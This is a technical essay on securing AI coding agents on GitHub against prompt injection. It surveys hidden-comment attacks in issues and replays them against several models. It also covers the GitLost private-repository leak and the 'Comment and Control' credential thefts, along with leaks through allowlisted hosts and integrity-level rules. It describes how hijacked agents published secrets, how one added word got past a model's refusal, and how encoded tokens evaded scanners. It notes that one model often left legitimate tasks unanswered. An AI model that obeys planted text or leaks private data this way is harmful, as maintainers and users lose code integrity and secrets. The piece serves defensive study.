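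An author filter would have stopped nearly all the attacks by outsiders. Thirteen attacks came from the repository owner's own account, including the eleven bait issues. Of the other 30, at least 29 came from accounts with no association with the target project, and a minimum of "unapproved" would have hidden their posts. It would also hide a crash report from a new user, who has no association with the project either. Requiring an older account wouldn't separate attackers from legitimate new users, since the median attacking account that still existed was 2.8 years old when it posted.

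Nakibly and Babo also replayed the attacks offline. They gave five models each item as an agent would receive it, with imitation tools that recorded the model's requests and executed nothing. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of 8 attacks (19%). The other four models (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and three Claude models) carried out none. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied with any attack.

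This is encouraging, but less so for issue triage than for other jobs. Seven of the eight successes were against triage agents, and a small, cheap model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue. Each model was also tested only once per attack, and no attacker adapted the text after a failure. Even if the attacks were 43 independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Resisting attacks also sometimes meant leaving the legitimate task undone, as Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs.

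### What one in 3.3 million means

The census found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a library that received 1,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year would get one about every 3,300 years. This is evidence that the danger to obscure projects has so far been small, and it helps explain why so many projects run agents on strangers' text without obvious harm.

But attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and four were on Google's Gemini CLI. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of those four was number 28,901, so at least one in about 7,200 of the project's items up to then was an attack. That rate is more than 400 times the average. The rate for a library that many other programs depend on is probably closer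 to Gemini CLI's than to the average.

The count is also a lower bound, because it covers only a sample of comments and leaves out attacks that aren't hidden and those in code, commit messages and agents' instruction files. The rate of attempts also doesn't measure how much harm one success would do. An attack that mislabels an issue wastes a few minutes, while one that steals a token with write access could reach everyone who installs the library.

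When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. A sorting agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read the hidden text.

### Endorsing a bug report first

One compromise for bug fixing is to let anyone file reports but show the agent only those a maintainer has endorsed. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works roughly like this. Microsoft says it responds only to users with write permission and ignores everyone else's comments, so a stranger's issue normally reaches the agent when a maintainer assigns it.

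GitHub Next considers it impractical for maintainers to vet by hand everything an agent sees. Maintainers have much less to vet when the agent only fixes bugs, because they need to check only the reports they want fixed, and somebody already has to decide which bugs are worth fixing. The reporter has to wait for a person to decide, but the maintainer does not have to redo the agent's work.

The weakness is that a maintainer may approve an issue without seeing everything the agent will read in it. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) with an issue, designed to escape detection, that led Copilot to insert a backdoor into the software if the maintainers assigned the issue to it. The Hacker News (2026) reports a related flaw, since patched, that let an attacker control a developer's Copilot through hidden instructions in an issue.

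The Copilot cloud agent now removes hidden characters, including HTML comments, before it reads an issue. This brings the text it reads much closer to what a person sees, but removing everyone's hidden text would also delete the notes that projects write to their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping it from the project's members and bots.

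The issue can also change after the maintainer has read it. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that Anthropic's GitHub integration is therefore meant to exclude comments added or edited after the event that authorised the run.

A maintainer may not recognise an attack even if they read the same words as the agent. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the issue that leaked private repositories was just politely worded. A person skimming it for a plausible bug might well have approved it.

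The endorsement also has to come from a person. GitHub Next's sample configuration uses "triaged" as one of its approval labels, and an issue sorter might apply that label. A stranger who fools the sorter into adding it also gets the issue past the filter that protects the bug-fixing agent. This is a realistic worry, since gpt-5.6-luna applied the attacker's chosen labels in four of the replayed attacks. The maintainers should make sure that only people can set the approval label.

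Rewriting the report is safer than approving it. The maintainer reads the issue, describes the bug in a new one, and sets the agent's minimum to "approved", so the agent can't see the original or its comments. The new issue can't contain an instruction that the maintainer didn't see, unless they paste in the stranger's text. They will be tempted to paste it, because the exact error message and the steps that trigger the crash are often the most useful parts of a report. A short error message is easy to check by eye, and a maintainer could reproduce the crash and copy the output from their own machine.

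If maintainers rewrite bug reports, a bug-fixing agent can fix bugs that strangers report without reading the strangers' text. A rewritten report can still pass on a stranger's false technical claim, but the maintainer has had a chance to doubt it. If maintainers just label the original report, untrusted input is removed only to the extent that they read carefully and the software shows them everything the agent will see.

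### What remains after the cut

An agent that reads only merged and approved content still reads a lot of text that outsiders wrote. Merged code may contain outsiders' comments and documentation, which the maintainers reviewed as text for programmers rather than as possible instructions to a model. The library's customer reports would also reach the agent, because GitHub treats every item in a private repository as approved.

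The filter covers only data from GitHub. GitHub Next plans to extend it to services such as Slack and Jira, but web pages and test output don't pass through it. Maintainers can block web access for refactoring without losing much. Test output is harder to give up, because an agent that can't run the tests can't check whether its changes broke something.

Dependencies are the largest remaining source of untrusted input. Nakibly and Babo also searched the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular repositories. They found hidden text aimed at agents in 107, of which four were attacks. One contained instructions for any coding agent to carry out a long series of downloads and launches without asking its user for confirmation. A further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories contained no attacks. Such attacks are evidently rare, perhaps because a project's maintainers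 usually control its README and have little reason to attack their users.

Giving a refactoring agent no web access and fixed dependency versions is about as far as a project can go in removing untrusted input. The packages the agent installs could still contain planted text, but an attacker who controls such a package can already run code whenever the tests load it, without having to manipulate the model.

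## Dropping private data and sensitive access

The second premise of the argument that every useful coding agent is unsafe is that the job requires access to something worth protecting. That could mean any of four things, and an agent can have one without the others:

- secrets in the agent's environment, such as access tokens and keys for outside services;
- private source code;
- read access to repositories other than the one the agent is working on;
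- authority to write to the project or to deploy it, which means putting a new version into use.

Willison's "private data" covers the first three. Meta's [B] also covers the authority to write or deploy, if the system at the other end is a sensitive one. How much of this a project can take away depends mostly on whether its code is public. For the small library with a public repository and a private one, it looks roughly like this:

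| What the agent could have | When it works on the public repository | When it works on the private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Unnecessary, except for some tests | Unnecessary, except for some tests and private packages |
| Source code | Anyone can read it already | The job requires it, and it is private |
| Other repositories | Tempting, because a customer's report may explain a public bug | Usually just the public library |
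| Authority to write or deploy | An ordinary program can hold it | An ordinary program can hold it |

### Public code and private code

Anyone can already download everything in a public repository, so an agent that works there without credentials has very little that an attacker could steal. But GitHub also stores information about public repositories that strangers can't see, such as automated scanners' warnings about unfixed flaws, and the agent may have access to it. GitHub's reference page for Agentic Workflows tools lists the functions for reading these security alerts in separate groups, which are not included by default. An agent that sorts issues doesn't need them.

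When a coding agent works on private code, the code it has to read is private data. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) describes a flaw that let hidden prompts take over GitHub's chat assistant and leak source code and secrets through the way it loaded images. GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off image display, which blocked that way of leaking data but didn't change the assistant's access to the code. GitHub could hardly have removed that access, since the assistant needs to read the code to answer questions about it.

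Some private code is much more valuable to a thief than the rest. A thief could use the library's unannounced security fixes to attack every program that still runs the flawed version. If the maintainers moved the customers' reports to a separate repository, an agent could at least work on the fixes without seeing any customer's data.

Most coding jobs stay inside one repository, but some need more than one. *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows* (GitHub, 2026) describes such a job at Microsoft's Aspire project, which keeps its code and documentation in separate repositories. Writers used to notice a new feature weeks late and then question an engineer who had moved on to other work. Now the team's workflow turns merged changes into documentation pull requests, which an expert reviews. The team set out to do this without a "write-everywhere token".

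There is a stronger reason to give the library's bug-fixing agent access to the private repository, because customers' reports there contain useful detail. A maintainer who is already rewriting a stranger's report for the agent can add that detail and leave out anything confidential, but then has to search the private repository, which is some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

Removing an agent's write access is easier than it sounds. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent only proposes a comment or pull request, and a separate job creates it. An agent preparing a release can choose the version number and draft the changelog without holding the credential needed to publish the package.

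### How GitHub keeps secrets from the agent

An agent can usually work without seeing a password if another program uses the password for it. GitHub built its Agentic Workflows around this idea.

On an ordinary GitHub runner, everything in a job shares one trust domain. Tokens and keys sit in configuration files and environment variables, where every process on the machine can read them. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design, warns that an agent with a shell could search those files, the workflow's logs and Linux's records of running processes. The agent could then upload what it found or post it in a public comment.

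GitHub wanted the agent to have no access to secrets at all. The design has four parts:

1. The agent runs in its own container, a walled-off environment on the runner, and reaches the internet only through a firewall.
2. The agent has to communicate with a language model, whose provider requires a credential. A proxy in a separate container holds that credential, and the agent sends its model requests through the proxy.
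3. A gateway in another container holds the credentials for GitHub and other tools. When the agent wants to read an issue, it asks the gateway, which runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The agent sees the runner's file system in read-only form. GitHub lays empty temporary folders over selected paths, so that whatever was there disappears from the agent's view.

GitHub lets the agent see the machine's whole file system, except for particular locations that it hides. GitHub says that keeping secrets from agents involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding requires compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository itself. A nearly empty container would expose less, but GitHub would have to repeat the runner's setup inside it and open the firewall to more download sites.

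A list of secrets to hide protects only the ones someone remembered to include. GitHub had to correct such an omission in environment variables. According to GitHub's *Releases*, the version of 17 July 2026 began excluding credentials that other jobs had passed as outputs, which could otherwise reach the agent's sandbox.

### Tests and packages that need a credential

A proxy suits the model credential because the agent uses that credential for only one thing. Credentials for tests are harder to protect. Unit tests don't need any, but an integration test checks that the code works with something outside it, such as a database or a payment service, and often has to log in. If the agent runs that test, the password is available to a process running code that the agent can edit. Planted text could get the agent to add a line that prints the password. Moving the login to a proxy would hide the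 password, but the agent could still do anything the account allows.

The maintainers could instead keep integration tests out of the agent's session and run them after it opens a pull request. The agent then couldn't confirm that its fix for a bug in the library's database code works. The later test job would still run the agent's code with access to the password, so a person should read the code before that job starts.

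Private packages cause less trouble. Downloading one requires a token, but an ordinary script can install the packages before the agent starts and then delete the token. The agent can still build and test the project, but it can't add or upgrade a private package, so this doesn't suit an agent meant to keep dependencies up to date. The agent can also read the installed packages, which are themselves private source code.

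### GitLost

GitLost, which Noma disclosed in July 2026, shows that an agent can leak private data without holding any credentials. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories. Its researchers worded a public issue as a request from a sales executive (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026).

One question in the issue was about the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent published that repository's README in its reply. The README contained nothing valuable, but the agent could have copied a more sensitive file in the same way.

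Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request when it was made on its own. It complied once the researchers added a single linking word, which made the request look like part of the task it was already doing. Most of the press coverage focused on that word. The workflow specified Claude Opus 4.6, and a newer model might have refused, but under both rules of thumb, developers should not count on a model refusing when private data is at risk.

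MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) examined the test's published configuration files and found that much of GitHub's design had worked. The gateway held the GitHub token, so the agent had no token to reveal. The connection was read-only, so the agent could not have altered the private repository. The workflow allowed the agent to write only comments, and its declared permissions covered only the repository it ran in.

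But the researchers had also supplied a separate token that could read the private repository. The gateway used this token whenever the agent asked, without revealing it to the agent. The agent could therefore read anything the token gave access to, which was enough for the leak. Hiding a credential protects against its theft but doesn't limit what an agent can do through a program that uses the credential on its behalf.

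GitHub's defaults also made the token's scope unusually important. According to GitHub's reference page, the tools can normally read only the workflow's own repository and public ones, unless a maintainer adds a token for other private repositories. Another setting restricts which repositories the agent may read, but if the maintainer leaves it out, the agent may read everything the token covers. A maintainer who added an organisation-wide token so that an agent could consult one private repository, and left that setting out, would have given the agent access to all the organisation's private repositories.

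Several developers denied that this was a vulnerability in GitHub. One, commenting on Noma's test issue, pointed out that the researchers had created the token by hand, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an AI. Another noted that GitHub already advises users in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory replied that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that the important question is how many organisations have made the same choice. The critics seem right that this was the user's mistake rather than GitHub's, but it is an easy one to make because one token for the whole organisation is much more convenient than one for each repository.

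In *'GitLost' Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi blames the flaw on a mismatch between where an agent has permissions and where its input comes from. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, thinks private repositories were only ever an organisational boundary, which held while every reader was an employee. He advises treating the contents of any private repository an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

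A Hacker News commenter called sevenzero drew a more practical lesson, that an agent should have no permission its user lacks. When an agent answers strangers' issues, the user is in effect the stranger. An issue sorter has to read strangers' text, but it can follow this rule for read access and lose nothing, because it needs only what the public can already see. The rule would make an agent that matches public bugs with customers' reports less useful, since its value comes from reading things the stranger can't.

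The flow was not new: Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server in May 2025.

### GitHub's response

GitHub did little at first. The Next Web reported soon after the disclosure that GitHub had neither fixed the code nor added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast, however, reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued no security advisory.

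The software also changed within about a week, though GitLost may not have been the reason. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* documentation from 12 July describes a default for workflows that run in a public repository: the gateway lets the agent read only public repositories, even if its token can access private ones. The 13 July release extended this restriction to GitHub's command-line tool, which agents could previously use to get around it.

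Some projects have a legitimate reason to let private data flow into public work, so GitHub's 12 July code change added a setting that turns the protection off. In strict mode, the compiler, which converts a workflow's instructions into a form GitHub can run, rejects the blanket version of this setting. A maintainer can still make Noma's mistake, but now has to make a second deliberate choice to do so.

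Under the new default, the agent in Noma's test could not have fetched the private README, however the researchers had worded the issue. This makes the default a much better defence than a guardrail that teaches the model to refuse. It also blocks one kind of leak that GitHub Next says integrity filtering can't prevent. But it protects only projects that use GitHub's gateway. Developers who connect another agent to GitHub with a broad personal token still have to restrict the token's access themselves.

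### Credentials that are worth little

When a job needs a credential, maintainers can choose one that is of little use to an attacker. The token that GitHub automatically creates for each job is a good start because it covers only one repository. If Noma's workflow had used only that token, the private README would not have leaked. Agentic Workflows used to need a personal access token as well, which someone had to create, store and periodically replace. DevOps.com reports that they can now run on the automatic token instead.

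A job that spans several repositories needs more access, but a developer can limit a personal token to selected repositories and to reading their contents. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps, which are registered programs with their own permissions, over personal tokens because the apps' tokens rotate automatically and allow finer limits. Private packages may not need a personal token either. Since September 2026, GitHub's dependency updater, Dependabot, has been able to read a private package if the package's settings grant access to the repository Dependabot is working on.

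An attacker who steals a token that expires in an hour has at most an hour to use it. But expiry would have made no difference in GitLost, because the token never left the gateway and the leak took a single run. Limiting what the token can access reduces the damage in both cases, so it should take priority over a short lifetime.

Integration tests are the best place to use disposable credentials. A script can create a database of invented customers before the agent starts, give the agent a password that works only there, and delete the database afterwards. An attacker who obtained the password would reach only invented data. This removes [B] for the tests, in the same way as running Meta's email assistant somewhere with no real data.

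Test databases can still hold sensitive data, because teams sometimes fill them with copies of real records, which are better at exposing bugs. A key to a test service may also work on the live one, or let an attacker run up a large bill. Invented data can hide bugs, since a crash that depends on an oddity in one customer's records may never occur with it.

A read-only token for one private package is harder to classify. It is much safer than a token for the whole organisation, but it still gives access to something private. Under Meta's rule, an agent either has a property or doesn't, so an agent with that token has [B] and needs supervision if it also reads strangers' text and can publish. Limiting the token still helps, because supervision sometimes fails and the loss would then be limited to one package.

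A coding agent can test a fix on made-up customer data, but it has to make the fix in the real source code. If that code is private, developers have to look to the other two legs for safety.

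## Dropping outward communication and changes of state

The third premise of the argument that every useful coding agent is unsafe is that the job requires acting on the world. The trifecta's third leg covers only outward communication, while Meta's [C] also covers changes of state. An agent that rewrites every file in a repository therefore has [C], but it lacks the third leg if no outsider can see the result.

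Willison has argued since 2025 that the outbound channel is generally the easiest leg to cut. Attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model, and access to private data is often the reason for using an agent. But stealing that data also requires an outbound channel, which an ordinary program can block even if the attacker fully controls the model. He praised ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, because no model decides which requests to allow. OpenAI warns that planted text can still make an answer wrong in this mode. That risk matters more for a coding agent, because other people may run the code it writes.

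Users may lose little if a coding agent can't communicate outward, but blocking that communication is hard. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) says that when sandboxing an agent, it is easy to control which files it can read and write, but "really hard" to control its network connections. He worries less about leaks in his own work because most of his code is open source.

### What coding work needs a network for

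Coding agents most often need network access to install packages. GitHub's recommended allowlist for its Copilot agent covers package registries for twelve programming languages, along with sources of operating system packages, containers, security certificates and web browsers for testing. An agent can often do without these hosts once it has started work. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex runs its setup scripts online and then works offline unless the developer chooses otherwise. Working offline suits refactoring and many bug fixes, but not a fix that turns out to need a newer version of a dependency.

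Documentation is harder to fetch in advance, because nobody knows which error message the agent will need to look up. Duffield (2026), in *Escaping the Trifecta*, considers an agent that fixes bugs in a company's live product. It struggles without production data, and it struggles with outside systems if it can't search the web. Duffield would keep the data if he had to choose, because the model's training arguably already covered most of what it would search for. Training is less likely to have covered a package released last month.

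A cache of web pages is a good compromise. OpenAI (2026) restricts its own staff's Codex agents to pages from OpenAI's cache, so a page's owner never receives a request that could carry data out. The agents still read untrusted input, because a cached page can contain planted instructions.

Some tests need to call an outside service. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer's tests failed because the agent couldn't reach Alpaca, a stock-trading service. A reply suggested that the tests had to send their requests through a proxy. Developers can avoid the connection by writing a stand-in, but it will imitate the service as it was when they wrote it. If a later change to the service broke the program, the agent's tests will pass and the bug will remain.

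Test data causes the least trouble. A script can download sample files before the agent starts, unless the agent has to choose the samples itself.

### What an allowlist leaves open

Most products use an allowlist, which lets the agent connect to certain hosts and blocks the rest. Codex's preset for common dependencies has 71 domains. GitHub's *Network Permissions* lets Agentic Workflow users choose hosts by programming language, so a JavaScript project needn't permit Python's registries. These lists stop the simplest kind of theft, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to send data to the attacker's own server.

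An allowlist of hosts controls where the agent connects, but not what it sends. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's network filter doesn't inspect traffic, and that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may let data out. An allowlist keeps data from an attacker only if the attacker can't see what the agent does on the permitted hosts. Many of these hosts are useful to developers because anyone can publish on them, so an agent could post private data where an attacker can read it.

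MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes how data could leak through an approved site. Claude Code had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for its tool that fetches web pages. Anyone can create a repository on the site, and the site counts downloads of certain files. An attacker could plant text directing the agent to fetch particular files from the attacker's repository, then work out the stolen data from the download counts, even though the agent had never uploaded anything. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and the entry lists no known use of it in a real attack.

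A developer can set stricter rules than a list of allowed hosts. Codex can limit the agent to web requests meant for reading. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a sandbox that by default lets an agent read from GitHub but not push code. Rules like these prevent an agent from uploading a file, but would not have prevented the Hugging Face leak, because the agent in that case only read. GitHub's allowlist for Copilot can also allow a single path on a host. That would have helped, because the attacker's repository would have been at a different path.

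Another approach is to stop the model from composing web addresses. Claude's chat product could fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that had come from a search, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages.

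Allowlists can also have gaps. GitHub's firewall for Copilot applies only to processes the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around it.

### The work product as a channel

Suppose a developer closed all these gaps and permitted only the host where the agent delivers its work. *Internet Access*, from the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, describes roughly this setting. It is the strictest of the agent's three network levels and the minimum the sandbox needs to function, but it still lets the agent open and update pull requests, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

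In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a set of attacks that used only this channel. He called them "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Working partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan got three companies' agents to give away credentials without any server of his own:

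- Anthropic's security reviewer read instructions in a pull request's title and published the credentials in a comment, as if they were a security finding.
- Google's Gemini CLI agent read instructions in an issue and its comments, and posted its own API key publicly on the issue.
- GitHub's Copilot agent read hidden text in an issue that someone had assigned to it after seeing only a harmless request. It saved the credentials to a file and committed the file to a pull request, from which the attacker could download it.

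The Copilot attack is the most informative because GitHub had added three protections. One removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands, but other processes on the machine still had them. Another scanned the agent's commits for secrets but missed these because they were encoded. The third, the firewall, allowed the connection to GitHub because the agent has to push code there.

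These attacks depended on how the workflows were set up. GitHub doesn't normally give secrets to workflows that start when an outsider opens a pull request from a fork, though some projects override this. Copilot also now strips hidden text from issues. Anthropic responded by blocking the command that had exposed the credentials, and GitHub said it was exploring ways to restrict the agent's view of other processes. Both responses make secrets harder to reach, but neither company could have closed the outbound channel without stopping its agent from commenting or committing.

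Guan and his collaborators then looked for the same weakness at scale in *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026). They built a tool that copied workflows into private test repositories with invented secrets, wrote attacks for them and refined the attacks that failed. The tool counted a theft as successful only if the secret appeared where an attacker could see it, such as in a comment, a commit, a workflow's output or an outgoing web request. It found 4,174 workflows, from a collection of 112,568, that an outsider could hijack, mostly to steal credentials. The researchers note that a sandbox may isolate files but leave such outputs open, and they recommend limiting what an attacker can see as well as restricting the network.

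One way to limit outward communication is to filter the agent's output before publication, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows do by removing web addresses and secrets. A filter can recognise an access token by its format, unless the token has been encoded. It is much less likely to catch private information that looks like ordinary prose, such as a customer's name or the description of an unannounced flaw. *GitInject* (2026) includes an attack of this kind, in which the attacker opens an issue, worded as a routine diagnostic request, asking the coding tool Cline to list private repositories in its reply. More direct requests to post an access token failed against two other agents.

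Limiting what the agent can write is more dependable. Suppose the library's issue sorter can only apply labels, and there are ten. Each label is on or off, so the sorter can reveal at most 10 bits per issue. A random 20-character password made of letters and digits contains about 119 bits, so an attacker would need at least 12 issues to extract it, while a single comment could hold the whole password. But the sorter then can't ask the reporter which version they are using, which is often the first thing a maintainer needs to know.

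### When only insiders read the output

In a private repository, only people who already have access can see comments and pull requests. If the agent has no other connection to the outside, planted text could make it copy every customer's details into a pull request, but an attacker without access couldn't read them. Limiting the agent to the repository this way doesn't prevent malicious changes to the code, but it breaks the trifecta while letting the agent keep both private data and untrusted input.

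The library's maintainers could use this arrangement for a job that would be dangerous to do in the public repository. An agent could compare a stranger's issue with customers' reports and post its findings in the private repository. A maintainer would then reply to the stranger and copy any fix into the public code. The maintainer would first have to check the fix for confidential data, because the agent might well use a customer's actual records in a test case.

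A page that only insiders can read may still leak data when someone opens it. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. The messages never went to an outsider, but the images they loaded could leak data. Comments in a private repository could leak data the same way if they can load images from addresses the agent chose. Access can also change later, since a project that makes its repository public will usually publish its old pull requests too.

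### Whether a proposed patch changes state

Meta evidently doesn't intend "change state" in its rule to include saving a file. Read literally, the phrase does include it, and no agent that writes code could then drop [C]. But Meta counts its email assistant as having only [A] and [B] if a person must validate the draft of each new message before the assistant sends it. By analogy, an agent that writes a patch and leaves the merge to a maintainer has not changed the project's state.

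The analogy is weak for public repositories. Nobody outside can see an unsent email, but a pull request is published as soon as the agent opens it, so it counts as external communication even if nobody merges it.

The second weak point is that a program may act on the proposal before any person does. Opening a pull request often starts the project's tests, which run the proposed code. Wang and colleagues identify a class of flaws in which an agent's output passes into a later script, so a stranger's text can influence commands the agent never ran itself. A project may also merge certain pull requests automatically once the tests pass, so an agent that can open one of these pull requests can in effect merge it.

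A sensible reading of [C] is therefore that an agent changes state when its output takes effect without a further decision by someone the attacker doesn't control. A developer can't tell from the agent's permissions alone whether a proposal meets that test, because it depends on the rest of the project's setup.

### From an edit to a deployment

The same patch can go through four stages. The consequences grow as more people and programs act on it.

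| Stage | How far someone can undo it | Who or what acts on it | Does the agent have [C]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in a sandbox with no network | Completely, by deleting the sandbox | The agent and its tests | No, in any useful sense |
| Draft pull request | Someone can close it and delete the branch, but can't recall what people have already read | Reviewers, automated tests and sometimes other agents | On a public repository, yes, because it communicates; on a private one, only if something acts on it automatically |
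| Merge into the default branch | A later commit can reverse it, but copies and the project's history keep it | Other developers, release scripts and anyone who builds from that branch | Yes |
| Deployment or published package | The maintainers can restore the old version, but can't undo what the new one did while it ran | Users and their machines | Yes |

Human review before a merge can catch bad code before it harms users, but it comes too late to prevent a leak. If a public draft pull request contains a customer's data, closing the request even a minute later doesn't undo the harm once somebody has copied the data. A flaw in the same draft doesn't harm users until somebody runs the code. To prevent the leak, the maintainers have to keep the data away from the agent or check the agent's output before any of it becomes public.

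Many coding agents already stop at the second stage. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, for example, can push only to the branch it is working on. This restriction makes little difference when a person was going to review the change anyway, but if a project wants an agent to publish urgent security updates overnight, waiting until morning leaves users exposed for longer. Maintainers also have to spend time reviewing proposals. An attacker who has taken over an agent could use it to flood them with worthless pull requests, which is one reason GitHub lets a workflow's author cap the number per run.

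Making the agent stop at a proposal doesn't limit what its code can do later. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that with a sandbox, even a successful injection "is fully isolated" and can't affect the user's overall security. That is fair for the files and keys on the user's computer. In the Hacker News thread *Living Dangerously with Claude*, the commenter matthewdgreen objected that the user will presumably publish the agent's code or give it network access at some point. If planted text had taken over the agent, the code it wrote would then leave the sandbox, even if the agent never did. Another commenter, daxfohl, called this tangential because Willison's talk was about using sandboxes to run agents without constant permission requests.

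For the trifecta, daxfohl is mostly right. An agent can do without outward communication when a script can fetch its packages beforehand and only insiders see its work, as when it refactors or fixes bugs in private code. For the Rule of Two, matthewdgreen's objection is more serious. A patch is useful only if somebody eventually applies it, so maintainers can at most limit the agent to proposing changes rather than applying them itself. The protection then depends on whoever accepts those changes.

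## Attacks that corrupt code without stealing data

An integrity attack corrupts code, a review verdict or a release, whether or not any data leaks. A developer can prevent exfiltration by keeping secrets away from the agent or by blocking every route out. Neither measure stops a stranger's text from influencing what the agent writes. The agent can write bad code without secrets or a network connection, and that code reaches the project in the patch the maintainers asked for.

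Data theft and code corruption can each lead to the other. An attacker who steals a publishing token can corrupt a release, and one who plants a flaw in a build script may be able to steal the token.

Most exploitable workflows let an attacker change something. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 workflows that an outsider could exploit by planting text, usually in an issue. The attacker could influence writes to GitHub, such as labels, comments and edits, in 391 of them, and files in 81. They recorded an outside network connection as an effect in only four. These categories overlap, and a comment can carry a stolen secret, so the figures don't show how many attackers would choose corruption over theft. Many of the possible changes are also minor.

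### Five kinds of integrity attack

An attacker can interfere at several points between a stranger's text and the software that people run.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Code the agent writes, for example by leaving out a permission check | When somebody runs the merged code |
| Hostile dependency | Which package the project uses, or where it downloads the package from | When a build or a user installs it |
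| Steered reviewer | The agent's verdict on somebody else's code | When a maintainer relies on the verdict |
| Poisoned instruction file or build cache | Files that later sessions or builds will load | At the next run, possibly in a different job |
| Corrupted release | The published package, or the tag that marks which commit is a given version | When users install or update |

An attacker can steer a reviewing agent without making it take any unusual action. The attacker writes the flaw in their own pull request and succeeds if the agent fails to mention it, which limits on the agent's actions can't prevent.

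Instruction files and build caches are useful to an attacker because they outlast the session. A build cache keeps downloaded packages and other files so that later builds run faster. If a hijacked agent leaves altered files there, a later job may load them even if it never reads contributor text.

### The integrity rule

Computer scientists described the underlying problem in the 1970s. In Kenneth Biba's integrity model, every program and every piece of data has a level that reflects how far people can trust it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply two of Biba's rules to agents:

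- When an agent reads data below its own level, the agent drops to the level of that data.
- An agent may not write to anything above its current level.

The reading rule records that someone else may now be steering the agent, and the writing rule keeps the agent away from anything that deserves more trust. Together they mean that output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted input:

level(output) ≤ min(level(input₁), …, level(inputₙ))

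The labels behind GitHub's integrity filtering lead to the same result. Together, GitHub Next's conditions for reading and writing require that an agent's integrity tags, *I*, satisfy

*I*(target) ⊆ *I*(agent) ⊆ *I*(item)

for every item the agent reads. The target therefore can't have a tag that any of the inputs lacks.

A language model's inputs are everything in its context window. *SPA* (2026) describes systems that give the context a single label combining the labels of all the information the model has seen. Wang and colleagues built a similar assumption into their detection tool. Once a stranger's text reached a model's prompt, the tool treated the model's output as attacker-influenced and tracked it into later scripts. Without that assumption, the tool found only 103 of the 496 exploitable workflows.

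The rule concerns possible influence, not error. A patch prompted by a stranger's issue may be better than one written by a trusted maintainer. An agent that reads a harmless comment and ignores it still drops to the comment's trust level, because nobody can reliably tell from the outside which part of the context shaped a model's output.

### From a stranger's issue to the default branch

Suppose a stranger reports that a small library crashes on an empty file, and the maintainers want an agent to fix it. We can number GitHub's levels from 0 ("none") to 3 ("merged").

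1. The agent starts with the library's merged code, at level 3.
2. It reads the stranger's issue, which is at level 0, and drops to 0.
3. It writes a patch. The patch is at level 0, even if the fix is perfect.
4. The default branch is at level 3, so the agent may not write the patch there.

Fixing the crash requires the flow that the rule forbids, because the stranger's report has to influence the code. Human maintainers also let strangers influence the code whenever they fix a reported bug, and projects accept this because they trust a maintainer to treat the report as evidence and not as orders. Nobody can rely on a model to do that, so somebody has to endorse the patch. A maintainer does so by merging it, which raises it from 0 to 3.

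If a maintainer approves or rewrites the issue before the agent uses it, the agent's least trusted input rises to level 2 ("approved"), so its patch can reach level 2 as well. The patch still needs endorsement at the merge to reach level 3, as a maintainer's own pull request would.

Software can't easily provide this endorsement. A test can show that the library no longer crashes on an empty file, but not that the patch adds nothing else. An AI reviewer that reads the pull request has also read level-0 text, so the same rule puts its approval at level 0.

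Content can also move up GitHub's levels without anyone endorsing it. GitHub Next treats content from some bots, including Copilot, as "approved". If Copilot writes a pull request based on a stranger's issue, another agent limited to content rated "approved" or higher may read that pull request, even though the filter would have hidden the issue.

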